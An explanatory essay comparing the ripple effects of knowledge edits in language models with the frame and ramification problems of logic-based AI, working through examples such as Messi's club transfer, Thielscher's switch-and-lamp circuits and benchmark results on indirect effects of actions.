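# Ripple effects of knowledge edits in language models and the ramification problem in logic-based AI

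## Editing a fact and describing an action: the background

Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a single fact that a language model states while leaving its other answers unchanged. In 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. A model whose training ended before the move still names the Paris club when asked where he plays. The obvious repair is to replace one club with the other, written (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami). But his league has to change too, because Paris Saint-Germain plays in the French Ligue 1 and Inter Miami in Major League Soccer. His country of residence probably also changes, since the clubs are on different continents. His birthplace, Rosario in Argentina, does not change.

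Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use this edit as their first illustration in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They use the term "ripple effect" for the other facts that a model must add, change or remove once it has accepted an edit. They found that popular editing methods changed the one fact well but often missed the rest. Decades earlier, a similar difficulty faced researchers in logic-based AI, who described actions in formulas and had a program derive the outcome. The ramification problem, as they called it, is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing them for each action. The related and better-known frame problem concerns everything that an action does not change.

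### What a language model holds, and how people edit it

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce an answer, the program picks a probable piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts over a very large body of text until the predictions are good. The file that stores these numbers has no readable entries for facts, such as "Messi: Paris Saint-Germain".

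Researchers say that a model holds this fact if it predicts the Paris club when given several differently worded prompts that mention Messi and ask for his team. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the typical test. For convenience, researchers also write the model's knowledge as a collection of triplets of subject, relation and object. The test only checks the model's answers, so it does not show whether anything inside the model is structured as a triplet.

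People edit models because retraining a large one is slow and expensive and can change answers that nobody wanted to change. They do it in two main ways. A weight edit changes the model's parameters, and many methods change only those in a few layers that seem to store facts. An in-context edit leaves the parameters unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt, before the question.

A fact may need editing because it has gone out of date, like Messi's team, or because it was wrong from the start, as when a model gives Frankfurt as the capital of Germany. Logicians treat these as different operations. Belief update changes beliefs because the world has changed, while belief revision changes them because an agent has learned something about a world that has not. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, describe revision as the process by which an agent modifies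 its beliefs when new information contradicts what it already holds. An edit written as (subject, relation, old object → new object) does not record which operation is meant, although the two should have different consequences. If Messi moved in 2023, the correct answer to "Where did Messi play in 2022?" is still Paris Saint-Germain. If the model had been mistaken about him all along, the edit should remove that answer too.

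How does one tell whether an edit has worked? The usual practice, as Cohen and colleagues summarise it, consists of three tests:

- The edited model gives the new answer. Asked to complete "Lionel Messi plays for", it produces "Inter Miami".
- The new answer survives paraphrase. The model also produces it for "Which club is Messi's current employer?"
- Unrelated facts stay as they were. Other footballers keep their clubs, and an edit that sends the whole Paris squad to Florida fails. The name for this property is specificity.

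Two sets of test questions, zsRE and CounterFact, had made these checks standard. zsRE pairs each fact with human-written paraphrases. CounterFact uses deliberately improbable edits, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, so a correct answer after the edit is very unlikely to come from the model's training.

A model can pass all three tests and still place Messi in Ligue 1, because none of them covers his league. The third test also requires whoever writes the questions to know beforehand which facts are unrelated to the edit. Putting birthplace on that list and leaving country of residence off it takes some knowledge of football and of how people live. A person can easily sort the facts in this example, but logicians wanted a program to do it.

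### The frame problem in logic

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early figures in logic-based AI, tried to prove formally that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. To complete the proof, they had to add the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, and every further action would require similar premises. They called this the frame problem. In its narrow form, it is the problem of stating what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

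A smaller example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, has only two actions, painting an object and moving it. Two formulas give their effects:

1. After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds: x has the colour c.
2. After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds: x is at the place p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The two formulas deductively imply that A is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, although anyone would conclude both. By Formula 1, A is blue directly after the painting, but neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Both formulas would still hold if moving A to the garden turned it red again.

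The direct repair is to write down the missing premises, called frame axioms. The example needs two: an object keeps its colour when somebody moves it, and it keeps its position when somebody paints it. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With fifty actions and two hundred properties, that is nearly ten thousand axioms, almost all of them too obvious for anyone to state.

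There is also no simple way to merge them. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the blanket rule that anything blue stays blue, and points out that it is false if the designer wants to allow for painting something red. Almost any property can change under some action, so the exceptions have to be stated somewhere.

The default assumption is that a property persists unless something changes it. This is called inertia or, in an older phrase, the common sense law of inertia, and the technical frame problem amounts to expressing it in a formal language. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises can add conclusions but never remove them. Inertia requires conclusions that can be withdrawn. Suppose a program has concluded that A keeps its colour when moved, and is then told that the move ended in a pot of paint.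 The program should withdraw the conclusion, but in a monotonic system the conclusion stays and the new information contradicts it. A designer could write the exception into the rule from the start ("unless the destination is a pot of paint"), but the list of exceptions has no end, and the rule has to work before the designer has thought of them all.

Logicians therefore built non-monotonic systems, in which a conclusion can be withdrawn when new premises are added. One popular approach had the program prefer outcomes in which as few properties as possible change abnormally. It failed on an example known as the Yale shooting problem, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) go through in detail in *Reasoning about Action and Change*. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a living person. In the intended outcome, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies,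 which is one abnormal change. In another outcome, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives, which is also one abnormal change. Neither set of abnormalities includes the other, so a preference for fewer abnormalities, which ignores what causes them, cannot choose between the two outcomes.

In 1991, Ray Reiter proposed a solution that returned to classical logic. He wrote one formula for each property, whereas earlier work had written one for each pair of property and action. For colour, the formula is roughly this: x has colour c after an action exactly when the action was painting x in c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting it another colour. This eliminates the frame axioms, and the number of formulas grows only with the number of properties.

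The word "exactly" means that the formula assumes complete information about what can change a thing's colour. A designer who later remembers the pot of paint has to rewrite the formula, whereas an open-ended default would have allowed a simple addition. The method works in domains where assuming complete information is reasonable, as do several other methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem more or less solved, and few of the people who work on it seem to disagree.

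### The ramification problem

Suppose a robot that keeps a database of sentences about a kitchen takes a cup out of a cupboard. It then needs to change the sentence giving the cup's location, but not the sentences about the room's temperature or the teapot's location. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon has left the cupboard too, though the robot moved it only indirectly and a description of the action "take the cup" would not normally mention spoons.

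Inertia alone gives the wrong answer here. The description of the action doesn't change the spoon's location, so by default the spoon stays in the cupboard even though the cup that holds it is now on the table. To get the right answer, the program also needs the fact that the spoon is in the cup and a rule that a container's contents are wherever the container is. Such a rule is a domain constraint, a formula true in every possible state of the world. It allows a single description of taking the cup to cover anything the cup holds. Otherwise, the designer would have to include the spoon in the descriptions of taking, dropping, washing and handing over the cup.

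Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call ramification the dual of the frame problem and credit Finger (1987) with formulating it. In their example, flipping a switch lights a bulb, the bulb lights the room, and a person can read in a lit room. It would be odd to list being able to read among the effects of flipping a switch, since it should follow from a general law about lit rooms.

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives precise criteria for correctly handling actions on stores of facts much like the triplets above. After an action, every general constraint and direct effect must hold, and stated facts that the action did not target must persist. Any other change must follow from the direct changes, and the system must work it out without being given a list of indirect effects. If an action's effects contradict the constraints, the system must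 detect the contradiction and not silently repair it.

In the Messi example, keeping his birthplace unchanged is part of the frame problem, and updating his league is part of the ramification problem. The constraint is that a player's league is the league of his team. Because Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, that becomes Messi's league too.

The constraint alone does not quite imply that Messi changes leagues, because it also holds if he stays in Ligue 1 and Inter Miami joins it. Similarly, the rule about containers holds if the spoon drops out of the cup and stays in the cupboard. In each case, the wanted and unwanted outcomes both change one further fact, so choosing between them requires something more. Later logicians used causal laws, which are one-way rules about what brings about what. The change in Messi's country of residence is even less certain, because no constraint forces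 a player to live where his club is. It is at best a sensible default, which news of an unusual living arrangement could overturn.

### The cost of checking

A second question is how a program can work out what follows from an action without going through everything it knows. After each movement, the robot could check whether every sentence in its database is still true. This is fine for a toy kitchen, and Dennett notes that the early robot Shakey lived in a world so bare that it could consider all its frame axioms. With anything like a person's stock of knowledge, such a check after every turn of a motor looks hopeless.

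In 1987, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described how most practical programs handle the computational version of the frame problem, and called it the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program modifies the data that represent what has changed, without checking the rest. It needs no frame axioms, because any sentence it does not modify stays in the database as it was. This is the standard solution, and a good one for engineering purposes.

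The sleeping-dog strategy can also lose track of the spoon. A program that updates only the cup's location and the cupboard's contents won't check the spoon unless its task involves one. Dennett makes the same complaint about an early proposal that an action changes only what its definition says it changes. In his example, he carries a plate of turkey to the table for a midnight snack, but the rule implies that the turkey is still in the kitchen. A designer can revise the definition of "carry" or "plate", but this creates new problems elsewhere. The strategy saves effort by assuming that someone has already worked out which facts will stay the same.

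### Dennett and Fodor on relevance

Philosophers turned that assumption into a much larger problem. Dietrich and Fields (1995) trace the change in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*. In 1969 the frame problem was a somewhat obscure matter in philosophical logic, but by 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor was equating it with the problem of how the mind works.

Dennett's version is a story about three robots. The first must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off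 while it sits outside the room marking thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

The first robot misses a ramification, which a rule about wagons and their loads would fix. The other two have, or can derive, what they need, but they cannot get to it in time, because sorting every implication by relevance means considering every implication. Dennett adds that perfect knowledge of probabilities would not help, because a robot might know to three decimal places how likely the bomb is to stay on the wagon and still not find that fact among all the others. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem in this wide sense, as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in context.

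Fodor thought the problem was deep because no one can draw a boundary in advance around what is relevant. He contrasted belief with perception, and *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them, so the process that produces the appearance evidently has no access to what the person knows. When we form beliefs, however, a fact from any field may matter to a question in any other; our botany, as he put it elsewhere, constrains our astronomy. If that is right, then no rule of the form "after this sort of action, check these sorts of belief" is safe. A robot could leave the rest of its beliefs alone only after establishing that they were unaffected, which is the task the rule was meant to spare it. Fodor called this Hamlet's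 problem, or when to stop thinking.

Fodor also challenged the justification for inertia. The default seems reasonable because most things stay the same when somebody acts, but Fodor asked what "most things" means. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his refrigerator is switched on at that time. Switching the refrigerator on or off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. This is easy to express in logic, since one short formula covers all the particles. But the example is meant to show that inertia is a reasonable default only for somebody who already describes the world in suitable terms, and Fodor saw no principle for picking out those terms.

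The point also applies to edits. If Lionel Messi moves from France to the United States, the relation "lives in the same country as Lionel Messi" becomes true of more than three hundred million people and false of nearly everyone in France. Nobody includes this relation in a test of specificity, and rightly so. But the claim that an edit should leave most facts alone then depends on which relations people choose to test.

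Hayes dismissed Fodor's argument, remarking that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". A more measured reply appeals to bounded rationality, the idea that a reasoner with limited time does well to stop early. McDermott observed that people often miss consequences of their actions even when they have all the information needed to derive them, as beginners at chess do. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, take the argument further. In their example, someone deciding what to cook for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and settles on osso bucco, without going over everything Granny has ever said about veal. Nobody weighs all the relevant evidence, and a person who tried would form very few beliefs. On their account, a sensible reasoner weighs the likely effect of a line of thought against the effort it takes, starts with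 whatever comes to mind most easily, and stops when the effect no longer justifies the effort.

This solves the fridgeon problem. Inferring that a particle has become a fridgeon is not worthwhile, because nothing further follows from it. But if somebody has refrigerated the food, it follows that the food will keep longer, and that has further consequences.

Fodor answered such replies by saying that a limit on search still has to fall somewhere, and that human fallibility does not tell us where. This seems fair against McDermott's point about mistakes, but it is less fair against Sperber and Wilson, who do offer a rule for stopping. Their rule, however, depends on a memory that already tends to retrieve related things together, and they say they have no theory of how memory comes to be like that. Dietrich and Fields argue instead that no physical system, including any computer, could meet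 Fodor's standard of rational belief. If they are right, the standard is a poor way to judge robots or people, though it would still be worth explaining how a limited system finds the spoon in time.

### From actions to edits

Most edits that researchers study are far simpler than the cases that worried Fodor. Two facts and one rule are enough to work out Messi's league from his team, with no open-ended search. Yet edits go wrong even in these simple cases. *SUIT* (2025) reports a trial of 100 edits about well-known subjects with two recent weight-editing methods, AlphaEdit and the paper's own. Both methods carried the edit over to other names for the same subject every time, but scored zero on questions that reach the subject through another fact, of the type "Which team does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for?", where the husband is Messi.

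One response is to include some neighbouring facts in the edit itself. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this for facts that should change and facts that should stay the same, and improves results for both. It also acknowledges that a finite set of neighbours cannot guarantee the right result for facts outside the set. Logicians objected to frame axioms partly for a similar reason, since somebody had to think of every case beforehand.

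The comparison calls for some care. The classical problem arose for programs that store explicit sentences, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers have argued that it arises for neural networks too. A sentence in a database does not change unless someone edits it, but a language model uses the same parameters to answer questions about many subjects, so a weight edit about Messi can disturb facts about somebody else. The robot lost track of the spoon because it lacked a rule about containers, whereas a language model may well answer correctly, when asked separately, that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer and that a player competes in his team's league. If it then places Messi in Ligue 1, the information was available but the model did not use it.

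Logicians found several things missing from their early systems, including general constraints, a direction of causation and a workable default for everything else. Do edits to language models fail because one of these is missing there too, or for a reason the logicians never had to face?

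## Two switches and a lamp: why constraints do not settle the indirect effects

A battery, two switches and a lamp are enough to show what the early logical systems lacked. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, works through this circuit at length. The lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed. This is the domain constraint, and in symbols it is

switch 1 ∧ switch 2 ≡ light

with ∧ for "and" and ≡ for "exactly when". At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Then somebody closes switch 1.

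The description of the action covers only its direct effect, the new position of switch 1. If inertia keeps everything else as it was, both switches end up closed with the lamp off, which breaks the constraint. One further change would restore it, but there are two candidates:

| | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | open | closed | off |
| Direct effect only (impossible) | closed | closed | off |
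| The lamp goes on | closed | closed | on |
| Switch 2 opens | closed | open | off |

People expect the lamp to go on, but the constraint would also be satisfied if switch 2 sprang open by itself instead.

This is because the constraint implies both "if both switches are closed, the lamp is on" and "if switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off, switch 2 is open". Both sentences are true in every possible state of the circuit. Somebody who finds switch 1 closed and the lamp off can conclude that switch 2 is open, but closing switch 1 does not open switch 2. Thielscher argues that the constraint contains evidential information but no causal information. The inference is sound for belief revision, where the world has stayed the same, but misleading for belief update, where somebody has just changed it.

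Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith noticed the jumping switch in 1988 but offered no solution. They also named the ramification problem. Finger's 1987 thesis usually gets the credit, but Thielscher points out that its subject was somewhat different. Finger used the logical consequences of a goal, which he called ramifications, to narrow the search for a plan.

### Writing out every effect

A designer could avoid the choice by including the lamp in the description of the action. Closing switch 1 then needs two entries: the lamp goes on if switch 2 is closed, and it stays off if switch 2 is open. This works for a single lamp. But if n sub-circuits share switch 1, each with its own second switch and lamp, the result of flipping switch 1 depends on the positions of all n+1 switches. The designer then needs a separate entry, or action law, for each of the 2^(n+1) combinations, which means 2,048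 action laws for ten sub-circuits and more than two million for twenty.

Adding a new constraint, such as one for a device that reacts to the lamps, may also require the designer to rewrite every one of those laws to include the device.

Programmers face the same difficulty with pointers, which are variables that refer to a location in the computer's memory. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, observes that in a large program it is hard to work out how changing one pointer affects all the others. But the underlying principle is simply that two pointers to the same location must have the same value. This principle applies to every action and is much easier to write than a list of each action's effects. So logicians kept the constraints and looked for a way to choose between the repairs.

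### Minimal change

In 1988 Marianne Winslett defined the possible results of an action by minimal change. McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, restate her definition, which has two conditions for a possible next state:

1. All the constraints and all the direct effects of the action hold in it.
2. No other state that meets condition 1 changes only some of the facts that this one changes.

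Once somebody has closed switch 1, the two repairs in the table are the only states of the circuit that meet condition 1. One changes switch 1 and the lamp, and the other changes switch 1 and switch 2. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both states also meet condition 2. Counting the changes doesn't decide between them either, because each state has two. The policy would exclude an unnecessary change, such as a lamp next door going on at the same moment, but it doesn't favor changing the lamp over changing switch 2.

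### Facts in the frame and facts outside it

Vladimir Lifschitz proposed in 1990 that some facts should have more inertia than others. Facts "in the frame" persist by default, and facts outside the frame depend on them. If the switches are in the frame and the lamp is not, a change to the lamp counts as smaller than a change to switch 2. The lamp therefore goes on and switch 2 stays closed, which is the correct result.

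The idea is still in use. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) distinguishes basic facts, which persist, from defined facts, which have no inertia and must be explained by general laws in every state. For example, whether a software tool is registered is a basic fact, and whether it is ready for use is a defined one. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* similarly separates stated facts from derived ones. Its update method needs no causal rules as input, because a reasoner recomputes all derived facts from the stated ones, and nobody can delete a derived fact directly. Causal information still enters when somebody decides which facts to state and which to derive. In the circuit, stating the switch positions and deriving the lamp's state already makes the lamp depend on the switches.

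Thielscher objects that a fact may belong on both sides of the division. He extends the circuit with a third switch and a relay, an electromagnet that pulls switch 2 open when it is active. Switch 1 now connects to the lamp when it is up and to the relay when it is down. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the relay and the lamp are off. When somebody closes switch 3, the relay should come on and pull switch 2 open.

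With all the switches in the frame and the lamp and relay outside it, a second result is equally acceptable: switch 1 flips up by itself, the relay stays off and the lamp goes on. Both results change one switch besides switch 3, so the preference for changing facts outside the frame does not rule out either. The problem arises because switch 2 controls the lamp but is itself controlled by the relay. A designer could put switch 2 in a lower category than switch 1, but would have to analyse the whole circuit to know that this was needed, and larger circuits would need more and more categories.

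### One-way rules

McCain and Turner changed the definition of an indirect effect. Earlier work had treated as a ramification any change that the performance of an action implies. They replaced "implies" by "causes", and wrote causal laws as one-way rules of the form φ ⇒ ψ. A program that has φ may conclude ψ, but a program that has not-ψ may not conclude not-φ. Thielscher writes their rules for the two-switch circuit as follows:

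- switch 1 closed and switch 2 closed ⇒ lamp on
- switch 1 open ⇒ lamp off
- switch 2 open ⇒ lamp off

The definition of the next state then works by guessing and checking. Let S be the old state, E the set of direct effects and C the set of rules. A candidate S′ is a possible next state if

S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢C L }

where each L is a basic statement about one fact, such as "the lamp is on", and ⊢C means "yields, by logic and the rules in C". In words: take everything that is the same in the old state and the candidate, add the direct effects, and derive all that follows. The result must be exactly the candidate. Mathematicians call such an S′ a fixpoint, because the calculation returns what went into it. Inertia accounts for the facts that stay the same, and every other fact needs a derivation.

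In the candidate where the lamp goes on, the only fact unchanged from the old state is that switch 2 is closed. From this and the direct effect that switch 1 is closed, the first rule yields that the lamp is on. These three facts make up the whole candidate, so it passes. In the candidate where switch 2 springs open, the only unchanged fact is that the lamp is off. This fact and the direct effect yield nothing about switch 2, because no rule has a switch on its right-hand side. The candidate fails because nothing accounts for switch 2 opening. The candidate where the lamp stays off also fails, because the rules yield that it is on.

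McCain and Turner's own example concerns a person who is either alive or dead, and either walking or not. The constraint is that anyone who is walking is alive. If somebody kills a walking person, the person should also stop walking, and minimal change gets this right. But suppose the person is already dead and an action has the direct effect "walking". The only state that includes this effect and satisfies the constraint is one in which the person is alive and walking, so under minimal change the action brings the person back to life.

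The rule "not alive ⇒ not walking" gives the right answer in both cases. After the killing, it yields that the person is not walking. When a dead person is made to walk, the person could be either alive or still dead in the next state. If the person is alive, no rule accounts for the revival. If the person is still dead, the rule yields "not walking", which contradicts the direct effect. So there is no possible next state, and McCain and Turner conclude that nobody can perform the action. In their account, an action is impossible if it implies a change that it does not cause.

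So a constraint should sometimes produce a further change and sometimes block the action. In another of their examples, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and somebody wants to paint the first one yellow. The decree should make this impossible, but a program that treats it as a source of indirect effects concludes that the second block is no longer yellow. McCain and Turner can write the decree as a rule that produces changes or as one that only excludes states. The bare constraint is the same formula in both cases, so a person has to choose.

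### Lin's "Caused" predicate

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, put causation into the formulas. Lin argued that ordinary constraints are too weak because they refer only to whether facts are true. He added a predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something unspecified causes the fact p to have the truth value v in the situation s.

In Thielscher's rendering, the circuit has the rule that if switch 2 is closed and something causes switch 1 to be closed, then something causes the lamp to be on. If nothing causes a fact to take a value, inertia applies and the fact keeps its old value. The program must also assume that nothing has a cause unless the action and the rules require it. Nothing then causes switch 2 to open, so it stays closed.

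In an online discussion of the paper, Grünwald objected that it is unclear what has to happen in the real world for something to cause a fact. Lin's standard example is a suitcase with two latches that opens when both are up. Grünwald doubted that the latches merely being up causes the suitcase to be open. The objection matters to anyone writing the rules, because the predicate's clarity depends on their judgement about when it applies.

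### One effect at a time

Thielscher's own rules have the form "a causes b if c". Here a is the effect that triggers the change, b is the indirect effect, and c is a condition that must hold at the time, whether or not it has just come about. The circuit needs four:

- closing switch 1 causes the lamp to go on, if switch 2 is closed
- closing switch 2 causes the lamp to go on, if switch 1 is closed
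- opening switch 1 causes the lamp to go off
- opening switch 2 causes the lamp to go off

A program applies these rules one at a time, keeping track of the current state and the effects so far. Directly after the action, the state is (switch 1 closed, switch 2 closed, lamp off) and the only effect is "switch 1 closed". The first rule applies, because its trigger is among the effects and its condition holds. The program turns the lamp on in the state and adds "lamp on" to the effects. The constraint is satisfied and no other rule applies, so this is the next state. In longer chains, the new effect can trigger another rule, and the program continues until it reaches a state that satisfies every constraint.

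Storing the effects as well as the state is useful because the state does not always contain enough information to determine the indirect effects. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both stay closed. If somebody closes one while the other is already closed, the one that was already closed should jump open. Immediately after the action, both switches are closed regardless of which was closed last, so only the record of what just changed shows which one should open.

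The difference between a trigger and a condition matters in Thielscher's hunting example. A turkey standing on an open trapdoor cannot be alive. If the turkey is there when the trapdoor opens, it dies. But the turkey is too alert to be lured onto a trapdoor that is already open. Opening the trapdoor is a trigger, and the turkey's position is only a condition. The one-way rule "at the trapdoor and trapdoor open ⇒ not alive" does not separate them, so under this rule a turkey lured onto an open trapdoor also dies. Lin's predicate can be used to make the distinction, since a rule can require that something causes the trapdoor to be open.

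Instead of writing Thielscher's rules individually, a designer can supply the constraints and a list of which facts can directly influence which others. In the circuit, the only influences are from each switch to the lamp. A procedure then goes through the ways of breaking the constraint: both switches closed with the lamp off, the lamp on with switch 1 open, and the lamp on with switch 2 open. In each case, it takes every fact involved as the one whose change may have broken the constraint, and pairs it with every other fact that could change to restore it. This gives ten combinations, of which the list of influences allows only the four rules above. "Closing switch 1 causes switch 2 to open" is excluded because the list doesn't include any influence of one switch on another.

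For a switch that n sub-circuits share, this produces 4n rules, so ten sub-circuits need 40 rules instead of 2,048 action laws. Flipping the switch triggers at most n of these rules. A new constraint adds rules without changing the old ones. In the worst case, a single constraint that involves many facts can generate exponentially many rules. Thielscher expects this to be rare, since in large domains each constraint usually involves only a few facts.

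### Counterexamples

Thielscher used another circuit to argue that minimal change is sometimes wrong even when the rules have a direction. Switch 1 now feeds both the lamp and, through switch 3, the relay that pulls switch 2 open. A light detector next to the lamp turns on if it registers any light, and then stays on. Switches 2 and 3 start out closed, and somebody closes switch 1. The relay pulls switch 2 open, so the lamp ends up off. But the lamp may have flashed before switch 2 opened, in which case the detector is on.

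There are therefore two reasonable results, one with the detector on and one with it off. Minimal change excludes the first because it contains every change in the second plus one more. McCain and Turner's definition also excludes it, because the lamp is off both before and after, and nothing in either state accounts for the detector being on. Thielscher's method finds both results because it can apply the detector rule while the lamp is briefly on.

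A year later, in *Reasoning About Actions*, Thielscher reported an example where this method also fails. A bowl of soup stands on a table. If somebody lifts only one side of the table, the soup spills and stains the cloth, but if somebody lifts both sides together, it does not. In the formal description, lifting both sides has two direct effects: the left side is no longer on the ground, and neither is the right. The program then uses separate rules to infer that each side is in the air. Because it applies one rule at a time, it reaches a point where the left side is in the air and the right side isn't yet. The rule about spilling applies at that point, so the program concludes that the cloth is stained, although nobody tilted the table.

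The calculation gives the right answer in the detector example because one of its steps corresponds to a real moment, however short. In the soup example, the step exists only in the calculation. Thielscher's remedy was to divide the constraints again, into those that cannot fail even for an instant, such as "nothing is in two places at once", and those that can lapse briefly while things settle, such as "the lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed". The program has to work out all the effects of the constraints that never lapse before any effects of the others. The designer now has to supply this classification as well.

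In *Causal Propagation Semantics*, Prokopenko, Pagnucco and colleagues found another flaw in Thielscher's original method. Suppose an action should leave p true and make q false, but q becoming false causes p to become false. The method ends with both false, so it discards one of the direct effects the designer specified. Prokopenko and colleagues fix this by requiring the direct effects to hold in the final state. They also think Thielscher dismissed minimal change too quickly. His method starts by finding, among the states where the direct effects hold, the one nearest the old state, which is itself a kind of minimal change.

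They rightly remark that "multiple counter-examples keep reappearing" across the whole field. Each proposal handled the circuits its author had in mind, and then somebody devised a circuit with one more part that it got wrong. The work has still made progress. The basic lamp has had a correct treatment since the 1990s, and Lin notes that causal rules also made practical systems possible, after years in which proposals had stayed theoretical because they needed too much computation. But the later examples needed more information from the designer than the earlier ones did.

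### What a person has to supply

All these solutions start from a fixed vocabulary. The designer has decided that only the switches, the lamp and perhaps a relay matter. If the bulb burns out, none of the programs can reach the right conclusion, because they have no symbol for the bulb's condition. Fodor's complaint that inertia depends on a suitable choice of terms applies here too, although the choice is easy for circuits.

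The designer also supplies the direction of causation, as a division of facts, a set of one-way rules or a list of influences. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, call the underlying assumption "domain omniscience", meaning that a fact changes if and only if the reasoner knows of an action that may change it. This is reasonable for a machine that somebody designed, but much less so for football, where a player may change clubs, countries or managers for reasons that nobody has written into a rule.

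The direction of influence can depend on where the change begins. Thielscher discusses a lamp with two parallel switches, either of which can light it. If the available action is "turn on the light", one might want the program to conclude that one of the switches is now closed, though it cannot determine which. To allow this conclusion, the designer has to add an influence from the lamp to the switches, opposite to the physical direction.

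Edits raise the same question. If an edit moves Messi to Inter Miami, his league should change to match. If an edit instead changes his league to Major League Soccer, his club also has to change, because Paris Saint-Germain does not play there, but the constraint does not determine which American or Canadian club it should be. A triplet such as (Lionel Messi, league, Ligue 1 → Major League Soccer) does not specify how his club should change, so an editing method has to get that information elsewhere, whether from the person making the edit or from what the model has learned about football.

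### Language models and written-out problems

Language models might supply some of this knowledge themselves, since their training data includes a lot of text about lamps and switches. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they can derive indirect effects when the prompt contains the whole problem. It uses eight artificial worlds from a planning competition, in which, for example, robots stack blocks or trucks carry crates. The prompt describes the world, the starting state and a sequence of up to 19 actions, and the model has to answer questions about the result.

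For one part of the benchmark they added constraints that produce indirect effects, and scored it separately. In the world of blocks, for example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can therefore make the lower block clear and, if it is on the table, stable, although the description of lifting mentions neither property. Some of these chains are four steps deep. The average scores were:

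| Actions in the sequence | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true/false | o1-preview, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading general model at the time, and o1-preview was an early OpenAI model optimised for reasoning. Across all three lengths, o1-preview answered 18.4 per cent of the free-answer questions correctly. The standard errors imply that this was seven answers out of about 38, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-4o's zero is harder to attribute to chance, because it scored between 76 and 83 per cent on similar free-answer questions about the effects of actions without the added constraints.

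The format explains part of the gap. A free answer typically has to list every property that now holds, so one omission makes it wrong, while a guess at a true/false question is right half the time. But Handa and colleagues read GPT-4o's answers and found that it often left out the indirectly changed properties, even though the prompt defined them. They suspect that the model had seen these well-known worlds in training and repeated the usual effects of each action, which did not include the new properties. o1-preview identified most of the indirect effects but was often wrong about properties that had become false.

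Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The scores show how these two models failed, but they are not an upper bound on what current models can do.

A year later, *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) changed the procedure around the model. ProRAC first has a language model extract the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. It then calls the model once for each action, giving it the current state and asking for the complete new state. In a last call, the model compares the final state with the question. Like Thielscher's procedure, ProRAC keeps an explicit state and updates it in steps, but each step is a whole action, and the model has to find all of that action's effects at once.

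The gains were often large. In a transport world called Mystery, GPT-4o's accuracy on the effects of actions rose from 45.5 to 91.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. But in a world where a robot visits the squares of a grid, GPT-4o's accuracy in tracking the complete state fell from 80 to 53.3 per cent, perhaps because the long list of connections between squares made the state hard to extract. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse with ProRAC than without it on several tasks. Wu and Liu found labelling errors in ActionReasoningBench and corrected those they could identify, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

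They give no separate score for indirect effects, but they list missed indirect effects among the typical errors. For example, when somebody moves a block off another and onto the table, a model may record the first block's new position but not that the other block is now clear. ProRAC also needs a person to describe each world's actions, with their preconditions and effects, in ordinary English. This is much easier than writing logical formulas, but the person still has to supply the knowledge of what each action does.

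## Doyle's truth maintenance system: revising beliefs by their recorded reasons

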